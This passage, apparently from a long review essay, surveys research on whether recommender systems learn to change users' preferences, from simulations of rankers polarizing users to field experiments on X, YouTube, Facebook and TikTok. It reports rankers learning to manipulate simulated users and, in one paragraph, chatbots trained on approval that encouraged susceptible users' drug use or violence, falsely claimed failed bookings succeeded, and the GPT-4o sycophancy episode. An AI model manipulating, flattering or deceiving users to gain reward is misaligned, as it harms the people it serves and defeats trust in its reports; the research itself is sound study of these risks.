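A real feed can influence users in many ways, and the horizons at which each becomes or stops being worthwhile can differ. If Bob and the clickbait reader were the only users, and a step meant the same thing for both, a horizon of two would avoid both incentives. But if the converted Bob valued exposure at 150 instead of 100, exposing him would yield −100 + 150 = 50 over two steps, against 20 for inaction. The system would then have an incentive to show clickbait at a horizon of one and conspiracy theories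 at every longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a company extends the horizon to get rid of clickbait and thereby creates an incentive to foster addiction. They show that no choice of horizon guarantees safety across all settings. A particular system might still have a horizon at which none of these incentives appear, but its designers would need to know how its users change to find it.

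### What counts as a change in the user

Because θ includes beliefs and moods, influence in this model includes more than changes in preferences. Freitas-Groff's viewer, who discovered a channel but kept the same tastes, could count as influenced. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in a person's beliefs or hunger should generally not count as a change in their reward function, but they doubt that current methods can reliably distinguish these kinds of change in behavioral data.

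In a middle case, people find out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure of her own preferences and infers them from how much she enjoys what she consumes, while a provider decides which goods or bundles to offer her. Varied offers let her learn her tastes, but if the offers overlap too much, she learns little from each new experience. For instance, someone who has only seen comedies with the same actor cannot tell whether she likes comedies or the actor. The provider can thus change what she chooses and what she believes about herself while her underlying tastes stay fixed.

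Engagement can even rise when nothing about the user has changed. In the formal model in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a group of users has a fixed taste for some category of content, and the platform chooses how much of the feed to give it. The quality of the match is

1 − (taste − share of feed)²

Suppose the users' taste for a category is 0.6 and the platform has been giving it a share of 0.2, for a match of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. A temporary campaign shows users more of the category, their reactions reveal their taste, and the platform settles on a share of 0.6. The match rises to 1 and stays there after the campaign ends. Taste is fixed in this model, so no objective could reward changing it, but someone who saw only the lasting rise might conclude that the campaign had changed what people wanted.

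### Whose baseline, and whose judgment

Doing nothing has no obvious meaning for a feed. It could mean no app at all, posts in chronological order, or a random selection. Suppose that after a year under an engagement-based ranker, 40 percent of the items a person wants to see are political. The figure would have been 30 percent without the app, 40 percent with a chronological feed, and 20 percent with random items. The ranker has then influenced this person relative to having no app or seeing random items, but not relative to a chronological feed. The clickbait example also depends on the choice of baseline. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as doing nothing because a site that ranks by upvotes would show it by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, showing news would count as influence.

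The choice of baseline reflects a view about what a platform owes people, so facts about users cannot settle it. An earlier study by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used random recommendations as the standard for "natural" shifts. Ashton and Franklin found the idea of penalizing unnatural shifts promising but the execution lacking. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead of forbidding it. One cap applies to the total distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline, and another to how far preferences may shift in a single step. If preferences cannot be observed directly, one can instead compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation. The caps still need a baseline, and the paper accepts that the right one varies with culture and with a person's stage of development.

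A second value judgment is which version of the user decides whether a change was good. In an example mathematically identical to Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana values the nudge at −100, and energized Diana values it at +100. Many people would approve of the nudge but not of Bob's conversion. A formula that uses only the numbers gives the same result in both cases, so it can't match both of these judgments.

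A defender of real-time reward could argue that converting Bob is right because the converted Bob really gains 100 at every step, but only by assuming that the two Bobs' ratings are on a common scale, which philosophers dispute. Carroll and colleagues point out that letting the original Bob raise his objection in proportion to the horizon would not help, because the converted Bob could raise his own rating in response, and so on without end. Clicks do have a common scale for a company, since each adds the same amount to the total. The engagement incentive therefore exists whichever Bob is right, and the dispute is about whether its results are good.

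Letting a different self judge the outcome creates other problems. If the initial self decides, Bob stays free of conspiracy theories, but a user who starts out as a conspiracy theorist receives them forever. Judging by initial wishes can also lead a system to influence the user. In another of the paper's examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable, and a system that served his initial wishes would push him into it and keep him there. If the final self decides, the system does better by converting Bob, even at a horizon of one, because the converted Bob approves. Carroll and colleagues also consider requiring that every version of the user regard a policy as at least as good as inaction, but for both Bob and Diana, only inaction meets that requirement.

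Ashton and Franklin propose asking users which preferences they would like to have. One of the two, for example, would like to like mushrooms. These meta-preferences can show that a change is welcome even though the recommender caused it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) adds that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone might be glad to end up enjoying opera but object to a feed that gave them the taste without their knowledge. The formal model handles such wishes poorly because its reward functions score the system's actions and cannot directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. Ashton and Franklin concede that even a ranker designed to follow meta-preferences could get around them by changing them first.

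## Whether learning algorithms exploit the incentive in simulations

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated which training methods lead a system to act on an incentive to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by its own outputs. A news feed can cause it by changing what readers want, or by driving some readers away so that a different mix remains. The remaining readers can be easier to predict even though their tastes haven't changed. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when an effective collision warning reduces the number of collisions in its own future data.

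Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. They call it "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would adopt the behavior more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden", and one that the learner acts on is "pursued".

If sports fans are easier to predict than other readers, a ranker has an incentive to drive the other readers away. A ranker trained only on the current click is not rewarded for having an easier audience next month, so the incentive stays hidden. A different training method could reveal it, even with the same objective. The ranker might still not pursue it, either because the pattern is too hard to learn or because other improvements are worth more. Freitas-Groff's doubt about current feeds rested on the second reason.

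### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple "unit tests" to separate hidden incentives from ones that are merely hard to exploit. In each, a learner can give up some performance now to make its next task easier. Training is supposed to be myopic, so a learner that makes this sacrifice fails.

The prediction test asks for two numbers in every round. Both are random with an average of zero, so the best forecast for the current round is zero for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous forecast for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero. If the learner forecasts c for the second number, the expected squared error on that number is

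E[(y₂ − c)²] = 1 + c²

Raising c from 0 to just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from the error in the next round. A learner that always forecasts zero has a total expected error of 1 + σ² per round, and one that always forecasts just over 0.5 has about 1.25. The higher forecast gives a lower average error over time whenever σ² exceeds 0.25.

Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each forecast to reduce the error in the current round, which pushes c toward zero, and doesn't account for the next round being easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often failed the test, even though the error formula was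 the same.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Because training counts only the current reward, the learner should defect, and cooperating counts as a failure. In a feed, cooperating would correspond to showing a less popular item today because it makes the user more valuable tomorrow.

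Again, plain myopic training passed and population-based training often failed. It failed even when selection happened after every round and used only that round's reward, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acts on a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. Learners that consistently cooperate therefore score 0 when selection happens, while those that consistently defect score −0.5, so selection copies the cooperators. It is a separate question whether the learner or the selection process is then doing the optimizing.

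A similar correlation can distort the estimates in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. Krueger and colleagues set its discount to zero, which should make it maximize only the immediate reward. In three of the five runs that they present first, the learner still cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. If previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of each move comes after that same move, and its estimates for the two moves come out almost equal.

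This failure depends on how the learner starts. In all 30 runs, the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and fixed the starting state as cooperation. Ten of the 30 learners failed. Without such a start, the learner always defected. The result still counts against assuming that a discount of zero guarantees myopic behavior, but population-based training provides the stronger evidence.

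Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests and eliminated them for Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated as much as 20 percent of the time.

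### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. The network learns to predict the click. Each time a reader is shown a top article, readers of that type become slightly more interested in that type of article. They also become more likely to return if the top article interests them.

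The experiment compared 20 networks under ordinary training with 20 under population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of readers faster and their interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

More accurate networks might simply cause more change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change above about 60 percent accuracy and less below it. They conclude that only fairly strong networks can exploit the incentive. The pattern also appeared only when the audience started out roughly balanced and readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

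This model fits Russell's claim about predictability better than most real feeds do, because selection rewards accurate prediction directly. That also makes it a weaker guide to a platform that compares policies by engagement. Context swapping did not help here, because the copies of the site developed different audiences and a network that had adapted to one audience could be wrong for the next.

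### Profiling, polarizing and matching

YouTube and Facebook did not use population-based training for their long-horizon systems. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines reinforcement learning, which is closer to how those systems learned. In the paper's causal diagram, a recommendation can lead directly to a click, which is what designers want. It can also alter the user's hidden interests, which then lead to later clicks. User tampering means choosing recommendations for their effects through this indirect route.

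Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests, meaning that it can change them and that doing so raises its expected reward. They say a system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy recommends something different from what the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's preferences.

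The definition of exploitation turns reallyeli's question from the 2021 forum exchange into a test, but the definition is broad. In the earlier clickbait example, a ranker that looks two steps ahead shows news because clickbait would disillusion the reader, and it would show clickbait if nothing could disillusion the reader. If trust in the feed counts among the reader's opinions, this ranker exploits user tampering by preserving that trust. Meeting the definition is therefore good evidence that a policy responds to its own influence, but not that the influence is bad.

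The simulation offers 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five users start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
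| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Left-wing articles have the same effect on a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing articles, and the centrist user does not change. The ranker's only inputs are how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked on. It isn't given these rules or the user's identity.

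Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning ranker to maximize clicks over the whole sequence. For left-wing users, it learned a three-phase policy. For roughly the first quarter, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's clicks on these revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse, while the centrist user mainly got centrist articles throughout. The ranker followed the same phases with partisan users it had not been trained on.

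A simplified calculation for the strong left user illustrates why the detour pays. It leaves out the profiling phase and assumes that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing ones from 0.40 to the maximum of 0.75:

- 30 left-wing articles: 30 × 0.40 = 12 expected clicks
- 8 right-wing articles, then 22 left-wing ones: 8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 expected clicks

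To reach the maximum in eight steps, the probability must grow by about 8 percent with each opposing article. Kasirzadeh and Evans say only that the average growth is above zero. With eight opposing articles, the detour breaks even when the probability reaches 0.51, which takes growth of about 3 percent per article. Even if the probability reaches 0.75, the detour earns more than steady matching only if the whole sequence contains at least 15 articles.

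The centrist is the strongest evidence, because a ranker that showed opposing content by mistake, or pushed everybody the same way, would probably not have left the centrist alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not report training a second ranker in a world without influence, a comparison their definition of exploitation would suggest. Their conclusion is still sound for this simulation, because in such a world a ranker would gain nothing by showing a right-wing article to a user it had already identified as left-wing.

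But the advantage was small. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Some of its random choices would have polarized users by accident, so its rewards don't measure what a ranker could earn without influencing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result worrying because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. The result also means a platform might lose little by giving up the tampering policy.

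The experiment used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Industrial systems use neural networks, which might settle on a good policy that does not tamper. The experiment shows that the best policy in this environment polarizes users, and that an algorithm guaranteed to find that policy does find it. It gives less evidence of how often the algorithms that companies use would do the same.

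Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), took the idea further by rewarding simulated rankers for shifting users' political beliefs. Sparr presents this as a possible future misuse and does not try to prove that anyone does it now. Russell describes a different danger, in which the designers want only engagement.

### Longer horizons and penalties

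In a 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues compared their ranker with a myopic one trained in the same way, which Kasirzadeh and Evans did not do. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, which lets a ranker get more engagement from them. Users also tend to drift toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy.

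The long-horizon ranker moved users far from their starting point and gathered them in one region. The myopic ranker pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues then trained penalized versions of both rankers, rewarded partly for engagement and partly for choosing items that users would have valued without the ranker's influence. They estimated those values in two ways, from users' initial preferences and from the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

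| Ranker | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker earned 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by users' initial standards. The shift under the myopic ranker was a side effect, as it is with any myopic objective. The larger shift under the long-horizon ranker is evidence that training exploited the incentive to influence users, and the 31 percent gain shows that doing so increased engagement.

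The penalty reversed the pattern but substantially reduced engagement. The penalized long-horizon ranker got 30 percent less engagement than the unpenalized one and 8 percent less than the plain myopic ranker, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that chose between them by an A/B test on engagement would reject the penalized ranker.

A platform could not look up its users' preferences as the researchers could. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model to infer preferences from the kind of records platforms keep, which show the items the system offered and the one the user chose. The penalized long-horizon ranker scored higher than the unpenalized one under both the inferred and the true preferences. But the model overestimated the unpenalized ranker's score. When that ranker was also trained on users simulated by the model, its combined score on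 the three measures was 7.17 under the inferred preferences and 3.36 under the true ones. A platform could use such a model to compare policies before release, but might underestimate the harm from the worst of them.

### Removing the incentive without removing the drift

A penalty requires designers to say which changes are acceptable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead tried to remove the ranker's incentive to cause any change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

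A path-specific objective gives an action no credit for reward it gains by changing a delicate part of the environment, in this case the user's preferences. To compute it, the designer picks a default action and estimates what the user's preferences would have been after that action. Training then scores each recommendation as if the user had those preferences, even if the recommendation would have changed them.

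Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that must fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the learner evaluates its routes as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the learner does take the short route. It can respond to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

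They then reran the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues with 100 random starts. They treated readers' interests as delicate and changed only the score that population-based training used to select networks. They tried three ways of estimating the readers' undisturbed interests, and each reduced the drift in interests without stopping it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate networks cause more drift because they show each reader the same topics more often.

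The experiment separates two causes of drift that are often conflated in this debate. Some of the drift had occurred because it improved the networks' scores, and it disappeared under the new objective. The drift that remained was a by-product of recommending anything at all. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The news simulation did not meet this condition. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already withstand many attempts to influence them, but note that stability is hard to prove.

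The rerun also exposed a weakness in context swapping. Swapping slowed learning at first, which kept the drift small, but later it improved accuracy and the drift grew.

Path-specific objectives would be difficult to apply to a real feed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot in general identify path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers would need a simulator of their users and further assumptions. Designers would also have to choose a default action, which brings back the problem of the baseline. One shortcut is to record a user's preferences once and keep scoring recommendations by that record. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who later became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old preferences.

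### Users who change because the programmer said so

In all of these simulations, the researchers decided beforehand that users would change and what would change them. A critic could say that the algorithms only found what the programmers had put there, and the researchers accept much of this. Krueger and colleagues state that shift occurs in their news simulation "by construction". Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon ranker would act on its incentive, and add that not every real setting will be like that.

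Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that they were testing whether a ranker would tamper with users if polarization was possible, whereas Krueger and colleagues were testing whether changing the training method increases the shift when the environment stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized. They concede that their simulation provides less evidence about how tampering would appear in a real system.

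This reply is convincing within limits. The simulations assume steps 2 and 3 of Russell's argument, that feeds change what people want and that some wants produce more engagement. They test and support step 4, that training can detect and use this effect. The ranker built by Kasirzadeh and Evans had no concept of a person, yet it learned to polarize simulated users by using counts of articles and clicks. The objection that feed rankers are too simple to manipulate anyone therefore fails.

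Training is less certain to succeed on a real platform, because the simulations make the pattern easy to find. In the calculation for the strong left user, eight articles nearly double the chance of a click. A real effect might be closer to the earlier example of a rise from 10 to 10.1 percent over a month, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else the user saw. In the simulations, a Q-learning ranker tries actions at random during training, so it eventually gets data on what follows a run of unpopular articles. A real platform's logs come from a ranker that avoids unpopular items, so they would contain few such runs. They would contain far more examples of influence through items that people already like, which is also the kind of influence hardest to distinguish from good service.

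Newer models change the assumptions about users. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), the ranker is a bandit learner that treats users' preferences as fixed but shifts them anyway, and algorithms that explore less can polarize users. Since this can happen without a strategy of influence, polarization in a feed is weak evidence that the recommender has such a strategy. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), users can reject a recommendation and find something for themselves.

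*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* models users who can resist more actively. The lasting partial shift described earlier occurs if a user always clicks, but if they click less and less often, their opinion returns to where it started. They can also adjust their clicking to keep the drift below a limit they choose while still reading some articles. People can resist this way only if they notice that they are drifting.

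A ranker may learn to manipulate people even if most of them are not susceptible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users in therapy-style conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged their drug use or violence, while giving the others appropriate advice. In another task, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues argue that results from simulated users matter as long as a small minority of real people give similar feedback. However, the conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment does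 not test slow changes in preference. A chatbot that writes its own messages also has more ways to influence people than a ranker that picks from existing posts. A milder problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *expanding on sycophancy*, explaining that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

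## What experiments on real feeds show

In the simulations, users changed because the researchers programmed them to. Field studies test whether real people change at all. Researchers have good evidence that ranking changes what people see, but mixed evidence that it changes the people themselves. None of the studies described here tests whether a ranker changes people because the change raises engagement.

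### What rankers put in front of people

An audit compares what a ranker shows with what a different rule would have shown. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

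The tweets the ranker chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. By a common convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The ranker's tweets also left participants feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Participants wanted to see the ranker's selection slightly more than the recent tweets overall, by 0.06, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. In Twitter's own tests, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the platform, so for political content the ranker seems to have matched what people react to better than what they say they want.

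When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's 20 or so tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, hostile tweets became less common, mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as frequent.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values participants said they held. Participants' stated values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the ranker favored when it selected from those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in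 a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the ranker then learns to show them more such posts. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. But replies made up only 6.8 percent of the reactions in Epstein and colleagues' data, and they say that researchers still need to test this explanation causally. The explanation doesn't require anyone's tastes to change, because a myopic ranker that learned which users like to argue would produce the same loop.

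YouTube's ranker seems to pull heavy partisans toward the center. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Most of the histories came from people who watched far-right channels. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from a history. One then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations, by rules such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

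On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had chosen, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. This difference stayed constant throughout the sequence. When an account switched from far-right to moderate news, far-right videos nearly disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos, but they stayed on the homepage longer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

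That conclusion holds for what the ranker adds from day to day, but it is weaker as a claim about where the preferences came from. The real people had used YouTube too, and if years of recommendations had shaped their tastes, this method would count those tastes as their own preferences.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok with automated accounts in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. They ran 323 experiments over 27 weeks and collected more than 280,000 recommendations. Exposure to partisan videos differed systematically and asymmetrically between accounts that started with Democratic content and accounts that started with Republican content. Because automated accounts have no tastes to change, the audit can show what TikTok's ranker recommends but not whether it changes users' tastes.

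People's viewing can also diverge while their preferences stay fixed. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, used Reddit's public code to find moments when one post's score had just passed another's. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6 percent more comments. Moehring then modeled a personalized ranker that maximized comments, holding users' preferences fixed. In the model, people who already favored publishers with low credibility saw and commented on even more of those publishers' articles, while people who favored credible publishers kept favoring them. A widening gap in what people read is therefore weak evidence that their preferences have changed.

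### Whether ranking changes the people

The largest effort to measure effects on people took place around the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics led by Stroud of UT Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes the project. In one experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for up to three months.

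These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Yet the experiment had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or their hostility toward the opposing party (affective polarization). Other experiments in the project, which removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources, did not detectably change attitudes either. Tucker told Marketplace in *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023) that social media is only one of many influences on people.

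Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, also found little change in attitudes. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, for up to five videos. A balanced ranker offered two videos from each side. A slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

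The slanted ranker changed what people watched but barely changed their attitudes. The liberal share of the videos conservatives chose, for example, fell by 12 percentage points, about as much as if they had picked at random from the videos offered. On an attitude scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the clearest shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Both occurred in the same experiment, and most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

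The study was large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and the choice of the first video measurably changed moderates' attitudes, so insensitive measurement is an unlikely explanation. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and the increase made no detectable difference.

In one experiment, the slanted ranker led moderates who had started with a liberal video to stay on the site 7.3 minutes longer. In another, it led moderates who had started with a conservative video to leave 4.9 minutes sooner. A ranker could therefore gain or lose a lot of viewing time while barely changing what people think.

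A longer experiment on a live feed did change people's feelings. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension, and a language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party or support for partisan violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down or added more of them for seven days. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

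On a 100-degree scale of warmth toward the opposing party, participants who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of change in American partisan animosity. Participants who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

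Although feelings changed, visits, time spent, likes and reposts did not differ significantly between the groups. The posts that the extension targeted also drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general drew more than other posts. These results are the best field evidence against the idea that making people hostile increases engagement, but they are imprecise. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07 percent of posts, against 0.52 percent in the control group, and the study was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

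*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of X's own policy, which Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did not, because they chose which posts to promote. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment could measure the effect of switching ranking on as well as off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, each relative to people who stayed on their original feed.

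| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative activists among followed accounts | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, 25.2 percent of the people who moved to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

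Following an account is a choice about what to see, so the third row is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a preference shift. Freitas-Groff's 2021 objection still applies, because some participants may simply have discovered activists who suited the tastes they already had.

The rise in engagement is also hard to interpret, because the groups were using different feeds when Gauthier and colleagues measured it. The ranked feed may have been more engaging simply because it contained more popular posts. To find out whether the changed opinions raised engagement, researchers would have to put both groups on the same feed afterward and compare their engagement. The experiment also doesn't show why X's ranker favored conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, but they also cite a study that found a right-wing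 tilt well before Elon Musk bought the company.

### What a null result can miss

A short experiment can miss a change that builds up slowly. Suppose each session on a video site moved someone's attitude by 0.001 on the scale Liu and colleagues used, a shift too small for their experiments to detect. If the shifts added up, 100 sessions would move the person by 0.1, which is a large change. If half of the accumulated shift faded before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.002. Measuring the effect of a single session can't show which of these would happen.

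Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Russell's argument concerns hundreds of items a day over a long period, so 23 minutes of video is a weak test of it. The Facebook and Instagram experiment is a much better test because it lasted three months, and any effect it did not detect was either small or slow to appear. But short experiments can also make an effect look more durable than it is. If Piccardi and colleagues had asked about anger only while people were scrolling, they would not have known that the effect disappeared.

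Another problem, besides length, is that switching off a ranked feed may not undo its earlier effects. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. Among the participants whose feeds were collected, those who had moved to the ranked feed would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts if they had gone back to their chronological feeds than those who had never switched.

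This could explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no change in attitudes. Its participants had used ranked feeds before it began, so comparing those who kept the feed with those who lost it would miss any lasting effect both groups shared. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment did become less polarized, as one would expect if the accounts people follow cause much of the effect.

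The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may also be due to differences between the people who started on each feed. Those who had chosen X's chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

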